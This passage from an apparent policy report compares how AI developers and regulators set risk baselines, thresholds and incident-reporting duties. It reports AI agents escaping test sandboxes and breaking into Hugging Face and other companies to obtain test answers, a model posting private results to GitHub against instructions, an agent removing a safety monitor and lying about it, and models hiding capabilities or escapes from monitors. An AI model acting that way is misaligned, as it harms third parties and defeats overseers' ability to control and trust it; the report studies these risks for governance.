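Some of these policies are changing quickly. OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI still applied the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. No replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised the new version four times by July.

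### A world without AI, or the world as it is?

Developers can measure marginal risk against a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

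Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains an unusually clear pre-AI baseline. A model crosses the policy's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later models don't make the threshold harder to reach.

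Amazon's framework is harder to interpret. Its test is whether a model gives more help than "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If "existing tools" includes other companies' chatbots, the baseline rises whenever a more capable one is released.

Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen without AI. Each of ten models raises the chance by 0.3 percentage points, and developers accept an increase of up to 1 point. All ten models pass against a post-AI baseline, although together they raise the chance to 4%. The fourth model fails against a pre-AI baseline, because the total increase has reached 1.2 points. Alaga and Chen warn that every model can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Small losses can also add up along a chain of medical devices, but each device usually replaces an older one. AI models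 can accumulate, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

A post-AI baseline is still useful for deciding whether to release a single model. If a group can already get the same help from a free model, refusing to release another may prevent very little. A strict pre-AI test would reject every later model that can give this help, even one that makes no difference. But a government that wants to know whether AI has made the world too dangerous needs the pre-AI comparison. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

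California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a pre-AI baseline in one place, its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). To show that information is excluded, a developer can therefore cite a textbook with the same instructions but not a rival's chatbot.

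Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the scenario could happen with the other one.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares this kind of reasoning to a case about asbestos. A worker has worked in five mines, and exposure in any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure in that mine. Some courts would hold all five owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

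### How large is the baseline harm?

Even after choosing a pre-AI baseline, developers have to estimate it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to express the cyber thresholds of different companies in one unit, the expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts N, the chance of success P and the harm per successful attack h:

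E[H] = N × P × h

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The baseline harm is $100 million a year. With a new AI model, they make 15,000 attempts and 6% succeed, so the harm rises to $180 million. The model's marginal risk is the difference, $80 million a year.

Anterola and colleagues then adjust for who can use the model. They set exposure at 1 for a model that anyone can use through a company's servers. Restricting access to vetted customers lowers it, and letting people download the model can raise it above 1. If vetting cuts exposure to 0.25, the added harm in the example falls to $20 million. A model can therefore pass or fail the same limit depending on how the company releases it.

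Baseline estimates of harm are very uncertain. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI raised harm by 1%, the added cost would be $5 billion a year using the worldwide estimate but $166 million using the FBI figure. A limit of $1 billion a year would allow only the smaller increase. Reported American losses clearly understate worldwide harm, but Anterola and colleagues treat even the $500 billion as a rough order of magnitude, and their other inputs are illustrative guesses.

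They also found that the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks differ. Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, whatever other tools exist. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a separate category in February 2026, although it still tests for cyberattack ability. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number.

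### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of the wording is vague. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to "currently available open-weights models", meaning models that anyone can download.

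OpenAI's clause is much more explicit. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the risks have changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is relaxing its requirements.
- It judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
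- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar clause, and Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. OpenAI argued that its safeguards could prevent only a limited amount of risk if a rival was careless. Companies may also worry about losing customers to rivals that spend less on safety, though Williams and colleagues note that no company gives this reason in its framework.

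The argument is sound if people who want to misuse AI always find the least protected model. Suppose three companies each receive 10,000 dangerous requests a year. Two of them block 99%, and the third blocks 80%. If nobody switches between companies, 2,200 requests succeed. If the two careful companies relax their safeguards until they block only 81%, 5,800 succeed. But if all the attackers already use the third company's model, 6,000 of their 30,000 requests succeed whatever the other two do, so the careful companies spend money on safeguards that don't prevent any misuse.

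Before relying on this argument, a developer has to get three judgements right. Williams and colleagues describe the difficulties with each:

1. *Has the other model crossed a capability threshold?* Developers find this hard to determine even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without being sure that the model needed them. A competitor's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated.
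2. *Does the other model lack equivalent safeguards?* Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't see everything by using the model. A different method may also work equally well.
3. *Would weaker safeguards leave the total risk about the same?* The developer has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful" and which safeguards it can relax without exceeding it.

A developer with an 80% chance of being right at each step, independently of the others, would get all three right only about half the time. The errors may also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to judge its rival's safeguards as poor.

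For misuse, the total risk stays level only if three conditions hold. First, bad actors must know about the riskier model, since otherwise they may stay with a famous one whose safeguards have just become weaker. Second, they must be able to switch easily, which is often but not always true, because running a downloaded model takes equipment and skill. Third, having both models must not help them more than having one. Williams and colleagues think this third condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at the steps where the other fails.

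The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it. A second company that lowers its standards exposes its own users to harm, and they were not using the first company's chatbot. The risk of losing control of an AI system can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. The models might also interact in ways that increase the risk.

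Standards might fall even if every judgement is perfect, because companies can each accept a small increase in risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices. Standards could also fall suddenly if one company was careless and several others relaxed their safeguards to keep up.

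OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival solves only part of this problem, by preventing OpenAI from using the clause to become the least careful company. In the example above, a company that blocks 81% of dangerous requests is still more protective than one that blocks 80%, even though it lets through 19 times as many as before. The condition about overall risk is therefore more important, but outsiders will find it the hardest to check. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

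### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic used to promise an absolute level of safety, one that didn't depend on other companies, apart from its clause about competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", though Anthropic never put a number on those levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the policy, from 2023, also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

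Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

The change makes only some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. Other commitments take effect only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. Anthropic's standard can therefore become stricter when competitors behave well, whereas the earlier clause only allowed it to loosen when they behaved badly.

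A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start if that was what it meant. The criticism is fair about the old promise, since people who relied on it had no reason to think it would lapse if other companies were less careful. But it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument that being the only company to keep such a promise might do little good. That depends on how much a careful company influences the others, which nobody has measured.

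Anthropic has also committed to publishing regular Risk Reports on the overall danger of its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these should cover models that pose a substantial absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. Readers can then see how large the total risk has become, although the reports don't oblige anyone to reduce it.

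### Comparing a model with its predecessor

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets companies use earlier models as a baseline. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model for a particular risk, the company can skip some of the work, such as having independent evaluators test for that risk.

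The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment. The company must also know in detail how the model works and what safeguards it has, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The reference will usually be one of the company's own models, because competitors rarely share that much information.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

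- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant tests of capability, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could raise the risk.

Like GAMAB, this rule depends on someone having already shown that the reference is safe. But it compares what the models can do, whereas a railway engineer would also want to know how the older system has performed in service. A company's most powerful new model will nearly always score higher than the last one, so it will need the full assessment. The rule mostly helps companies that release smaller or cheaper versions of a model they have already tested. If regulators insist on a fully assessed reference, the rule should also prevent long chains of comparisons like the one behind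 the ASR XL hip.

Anthropic also uses a past baseline when it plans to keep its protections at least as strong as before, but the baseline is its past safeguards rather than past risk. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the next model gives twice as much help with the remaining 1%, the same filter leaves more risk than before.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can also show that something has gone wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model reportedly did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and on staying within what users had authorised. A rule of "no worse than the last model" would have blocked its release. But OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that it was not simply comparing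 the model with GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra would also be a poor baseline for honesty. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. A new model that did this just as often would pass a comparison with its predecessor.

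OpenAI wants to rely more on safety cases, as the UN rules for self-driving cars do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it describes them as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft and nuclear plants will be difficult. A safety case doesn't require comparison with a predecessor, but someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

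### Fixed numbers can be lenient

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set an absolute threshold for honesty in its framework of August 2025. It used a test called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answers with what it otherwise treats as true. To be released, a model had to be dishonest in less than half of the cases.

This limit is precise, and anyone with access to the model and the test can check it, but it is very loose. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning mode of its successor, Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 was within the limit, although it would have failed a rule requiring each model to be no more dishonest than its predecessor.

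In August 2025, before Grok 4.1, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of about 72%. The company argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model to write code rather than as a general assistant. Critics replied that the framework contained no such exemption. A company may have good reasons to apply different limits to different products, but it should set them before it sees the results. Programmers also need to know whether a coding model has run the tests it claims to have run.

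Fixed numbers in AI laws mostly define how bad an outcome has to be for the law to cover it, rather than how often it may happen. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to deal with catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An aviation regulator would also specify a permitted probability, such as one in a billion per flight hour. Without one, developers don't know how unlikely they have to make these disasters.

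In the Seoul Commitments of 2024, AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The commitments let the companies decide where those thresholds should be.

### How fast is too fast?

When AI systems take over AI research, developers can't easily list the ways people might be harmed. The main worry is that new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic therefore uses the speed of past progress as a baseline.

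Its current threshold can be reached in either of two ways. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Otherwise, Anthropic looks for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It compares the new rate with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models when AI contributed little to the research. The new rate has to be at least twice as high as both:

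r_new ≥ 2 × max(r_expected, r_fastest)

Suppose an index of AI ability once rose by 12 points a year over three generations, and Anthropic would now expect 15. The threshold would then be 30 points a year, twice the expected rate. Anthropic also has to find it plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the acceleration, and that the trend is likely to lead to even faster progress.

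Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Twice that rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains that it reworded this phrase after readers pointed out that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That is different because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

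Using the fastest past rate of progress as a baseline resembles a worst-record rule, since rapid progress is the hazard. But Anthropic excludes periods when AI contributed significantly to the research, so one burst of AI-driven progress can't raise that part of the baseline for the next burst. Reaching the threshold also requires stronger protections, whereas a worst-record rule just permits everything below the record.

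Anterola and colleagues propose an industry-wide threshold, which they believe could already cover the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. Evaluators would choose a measure of AI progress, work out its past trend, then test whether a new model breaks that trend. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily because it depends on results rather than on a company's account of its own research.

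It has two weaknesses. A trend becomes clear only after several models, by which time the acceleration may be well under way. The past rate may also have been too fast already. Fischhoff and colleagues made the same objection to Starr's accident statistics.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting the pace directly, in principles for AI legislation set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that one proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of such self-improvement a year. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. These absolute limits don't require anyone to measure how fast AI is improving, though someone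 must decide which models are "much more capable".

### Limits relative to human ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve and as people become more capable.

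Human performance is a minimum safety standard for a self-driving car, whereas OpenAI's proposal uses human ability to set a maximum for what an AI system can do. It sets this limit because people may be unable to supervise a system that far exceeds their understanding, even if its developers designed it to follow human intentions.

The post gives no number for how far beyond human ability is too far. Its first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. The idea comes from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days before the post.

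If a model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over n pieces is:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower number means better predictions. The Vanguard USA gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, these models typically assigned the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50%.

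Small differences in perplexity can therefore go with large differences in what a model can do. Pachocki didn't specify a limit, but a hypothetical shared one might stop developers from going below 0.70 until they had a better way of monitoring their models. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also left open what developers would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it, and who would check.

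Pachocki acknowledges several problems with the measure. Developers test their models on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code. Models can also become more capable by reasoning for longer before they answer, which doesn't lower their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more powerful system.

Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than humans did. Those models were far less capable than people at most other things. Regulators could use the proposed measure to rank similar models, but they couldn't use it to determine how far any of them exceeds human ability. The first limit would in effect be an absolute threshold, with human ability as the reason for having it.

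### Does any AI rule use the worst record?

The competitor clauses come closest to a worst-record rule because they can let the least responsible company set the standard for the rest, but they are narrower. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so an old failure by a model that nobody uses any more would be weak grounds for using it. The clause also requires OpenAI to judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, whereas a worst-record rule would permit the new model without that judgment.

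The EU's code of practice exempts a model from its security commitment, which includes protection against theft, if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Each time someone releases a downloadable model more capable than the existing ones, the exemption extends to more capable models, just as a limit set at the worst past year rises after each new worst year. The exemption can't shrink again, because developers can't take back copies that people already have.

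This exemption is better justified than most, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, so strict security would protect almost nothing. Williams and colleagues think the code may allow this reasoning for security but find it unclear whether companies can also use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or accidents. The argument about theft works only if the models are compared on the capabilities that matter. A specialised biology model could be worse than a free chatbot at nearly everything and still be much more useful to someone designing a virus.

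## Which industry baselines can be carried over to AI releases?

Regulators can't yet carry over the numerical baselines of aviation, rail or nuclear power to AI releases, because those numbers come from long accident records that AI developers don't have. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into several outside companies, but the public doesn't know how many tasks the agents had carried out or how many other incidents there were. Regulators can still borrow incident reporting, fixed comparators and the rule that developers must prove their products safe enough, because these work without a long record.

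### When is another industry's baseline informative?

A past accident rate helps people judge a new product under six conditions:

1. Somebody counts the exposure, such as the flights or miles in which an accident could have happened.
2. Companies report nearly all incidents. Otherwise a clean record may only mean that nobody looked.
3. The design changes slowly, so the old product's record is evidence about the new one.
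4. Failures are largely independent, so a single fault can't cause hundreds of accidents at once.
5. The harm has a limit. An average of past accidents means little if the next one could be a million times worse.
6. The product replaces a comparable service, so people can choose between the old risk and the new one.

Commercial aviation meets these conditions fairly well. Airlines log every flight, crashes are hard to hide, and an aircraft type stays in service for decades. Most crashes have separate causes, even the worst kill hundreds of people rather than millions, and a new airliner carries the same passengers as the one it replaces. AI releases meet few of the conditions, though some gaps are easier to close than others.

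### What is the AI equivalent of a flight hour?

An agent's task can be a ten-second search or a ten-hour programming job. A limit of one serious failure per billion tasks would allow 3,600 times as many failures per hour of work on the short tasks as on the long ones. Whichever unit a developer chose, one in a billion would also lack the justification it has in aviation, where regulators derived it from aircraft accident records.

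Counting incidents is difficult too. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED.

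Suppose OpenAI had run a million tasks of this kind. A regulator would get a rate of 1 per million tasks if it counted break-ins and 17,000 per million if it counted the agents' actions. The first figure shows how often agents got out, and the second mostly shows how much they did afterwards. Either could serve as a baseline, but only if every developer used the same one.

Exposure would also have to be measured by the amount of testing rather than public use. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Dividing the break-in by the hundreds of millions of tasks customers might run would produce a tiny rate that doesn't measure how dangerous the tests were. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight, according to Transformer's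 *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

### What rate do the 2026 incidents give?

OpenAI disclosed a second incident the day before it explained the Hugging Face breach. An unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Transformer reports that at least ten weeks passed before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had breached three companies after escaping from testing, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

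These disclosures add up to three incidents or five, depending on whether Anthropic's breaches count as one failure of testing or three. Even if all five were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would run from 1.6 to 11.7, so the rate would have a sevenfold range even if the exact number of tasks were known. The incidents also involved two companies and several models under different test conditions, so a pooled rate would describe none of them well.

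Unreported incidents matter even more. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents and reports 9, while another has 20 and notices only 4. The second looks less than half as dangerous even though it had twice as many incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A safety limit based on a company's own reported incidents would strengthen the incentive to stay quiet, since every report could count against the company's next release.

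Better monitoring can have a similar effect on the record. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. If a company used to notice 30% of incidents and now notices 90%, its recorded rate will triple even if the true rate stays the same. A baseline from before the improvement would then be far too strict. This seems to have happened to some European rail targets after countries under-reported casualties in the early years.

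### Do reporting laws fill the gap?

Reporting duties have grown quickly. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the following deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Rule | In effect | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
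| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, for companies that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The American deadlines are short, but they apply to few incidents. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident" that covers four kinds of event. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

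Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably didn't qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or simply used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. A higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to establish, because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries. On this reading, a developer whose agents hacked another company could report no incidents that year and still comply fully with SB 53.

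The public will see little of what developers do report. California's emergency services office, Cal OES, collects the incident reports, along with periodic summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, Cal OES must publish annual reports on the incidents, but these will be anonymised, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law also bars Cal OES from including anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity (text available from Counsel Stack).

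Outsiders therefore won't be able to work out a rate for each developer. California's officials will know which company sent each report, but they may not know how many tasks the company's agents carried out, because a report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary. The internal-use summaries could include this number, but SB 53 sets no minimum for what they must contain.

The EU code requires more detail, including the root cause and the chain of events, and companies must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This makes the reports more useful for preventing a repeat, but a regulator would still need the number of tasks to calculate an incident rate.

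SB 53 may work better as a way to generate evidence for later policies, which is how Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Arnold and Llerena want to widen the duty to any event likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. They also expect the scope to change as some incidents become familiar.

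Changing which incidents must be reported would help governments learn, but it would make the recorded rates hard to compare across years. If officials stopped collecting reports of a familiar kind of incident, the recorded rate would fall while the true rate stayed the same. Regulators could avoid this by keeping one narrow definition unchanged for years, such as "an agent gained access to a computer system without permission", and collecting other reports alongside it.

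### How "no worse" can mean ten times the harm

Even a perfectly measured rate can be a poor baseline when use grows fast. In an invented example, an AI company's agents carry out 50 million tasks a month. For every million tasks, they take 2 serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting a customer's files or logging into a system without permission. That makes 100 such actions a month.

The company then releases a new model with exactly the same rate. The model is cheaper and more capable, so customers give it 500 million tasks a month:

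2 × 10⁻⁶ × 500,000,000 = 1,000 serious unauthorised actions a month

Ten times as many serious actions now happen, even though the release is "no worse" than its predecessor. To keep the number of serious actions at 100, the company would have to cut the rate to 0.2 per million.

A rule of "no worse than before" is much more reasonable in an industry that grows slowly. If tenfold growth takes a year, the incident rate has to fall by about 17.5% every month to keep the number of incidents level. Boeing's figures show airline departures growing by a little over 20% in two decades, so airlines had twenty years to make a similar reduction.

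As with the infusion pumps, whether the 900 additional unauthorised actions are a net loss depends on what the new tasks replaced. If human employees would otherwise have done all 450 million tasks and taken 3 unauthorised actions per million, the agents prevented 450 unauthorised actions.

A regulator can usually find out what a tram or an infusion pump replaces. A general-purpose model might replace a search engine for one customer and a junior programmer for another, while a third uses it for work that nobody did before. Ziosi and colleagues note that product safety standards start from a system's intended use, whereas assessors of general-purpose AI also have to anticipate unintended uses and misuse, and the methods for this are immature. Comparing AI with what it replaces is easier for a single service, such as processing insurance claims, than for a whole model.

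Because AI models handle so many tasks, developers could build a statistical record for frequent harms much faster than airlines can, provided that they notice the failures. To show that the new model took at most 2 serious actions per million tasks, a company would need 1.5 million tasks without one, by the same rule that gave 275 million miles for self-driving cars. This would take nine days if the company first gave the model only 1% of the 500 million monthly tasks. A model with a true rate of 0.2 per million would have a 74% chance of completing those 1.5 million tasks without a serious action, compared with 5% for a model at 2 per million.

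### Can an old model's record vouch for a new one?

French tram builders normally need a reference system with at least two years of good service. An AI developer who followed this rule in late 2026 would have to compare a new model with one from 2024 or earlier, which would be far less capable. A more recent model would be a closer match but have a shorter record.

Slow disclosure makes the record even shorter. If a company releases a new model every three months and takes ten weeks to disclose an incident, outsiders learn about it when the next model is almost ready. The old model's record can also omit dangers that come with new abilities. A model that can't find unknown software vulnerabilities will never use one to escape from a test, however many tasks it completes.

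The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar point about risk limits. Aviation regulators can set a permitted probability of catastrophe because they have empirical data. The forum considers such limits hard to implement for advanced AI because the models have many uses and complex effects on society. Its members have an interest in this view, since they would have to meet any such limit, but that doesn't make it wrong.

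AI models also create a measurement problem that trains don't. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that a model might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a million safe test tasks may be poor evidence of how it will behave in use. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits on that rate.

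### When one fault affects every copy

Aviation engineers reduce risk with redundancy. If two systems each fail on one flight in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on one flight in a million. OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, including isolated environments, monitoring and training the model to behave as intended.

Suppose an agent escapes from its isolated environment in 1 of 1,000 test runs, and the monitoring system misses 1% of dangerous behaviour. If these failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed once in 100,000 runs. But an agent capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding what it does. If the monitoring system misses half the escapes, an agent escapes unnoticed once in 2,000 runs, fifty times as often.

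Copies of the same model also share its faults. A weakness that leads one agent to misuse a password may lead thousands of others to do the same on the same day. Aircraft of the same type can share faults too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after the same software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and regulators around the world grounded the type. An AI company could withdraw a faulty model from its own servers faster than airlines can ground a fleet, but it couldn't recall copies that people had downloaded.

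The possible harm from AI has no clear upper limit either. Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 incidents a year that cost $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, which adds $100 million a year in expected harm. A 20-year record would have a 98% chance of containing no such disaster, so it would probably show only the $10 million a year and miss the $100 million. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can learn gradually from accidents, as older industries did, because a single accident might be global and irreversible.

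### Which AI harms have a natural rate?

Pandemics happen without AI. The influenza of 1918 and COVID-19 each killed more than ten million people by most estimates, and they are the only respiratory pandemics since 1918 to have done so. This suggests a background rate of about one every 50 years, but with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 450 years to one every 15. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, as some scientists suspect, only one of the two was natural.

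A regulator could let AI add a fraction of this rate. At a twentieth, the fraction used in MEM, AI could add a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of such a pandemic. With ten million deaths per pandemic, that is 10,000 expected deaths a year. A fraction of 0.1%, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for nuclear plants, would allow 200. The natural rate gives no basis for choosing the fraction. It also reflects only natural diseases, and an engineered one could be worse.

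Cyberattacks also have a baseline, though it is a crime rate rather than a natural rate. Koessler and colleagues distinguish such established harms from new ones, such as an AI system acting outside human control. They recommend stating the permitted increase in absolute terms. Even a small percentage increase in cybercrime could do a great deal of harm. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, the rough estimate that Anterola and colleagues used, a 10% increase would add $50 billion.

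The natural rate of break-ins by autonomous agents is zero, because they require software that someone has built. A threshold set as a multiple of that rate would also be zero, so a regulator who wanted to permit any risk would have to set an absolute threshold and justify the number on other grounds.

| Harm | Rate without AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Natural rate, from very few events | An engineered disease could be worse than natural ones |
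| Cyberattack by criminals | Past rate of crime | Estimates of the cost differ widely |
| Errors in office work | Human error rate | Organisations often don't record it |
| Break-in by an autonomous agent | None | Any limit has to be absolute |

For the last of these, a company could compare its agents with human employees who abuse their access. The comparison would be informative if the agents took over the employees' work. It would be much less informative for the Hugging Face breach, because a human security tester given the same exercise would almost never break into an uninvolved company to get the answers.

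### The case for borrowing limits

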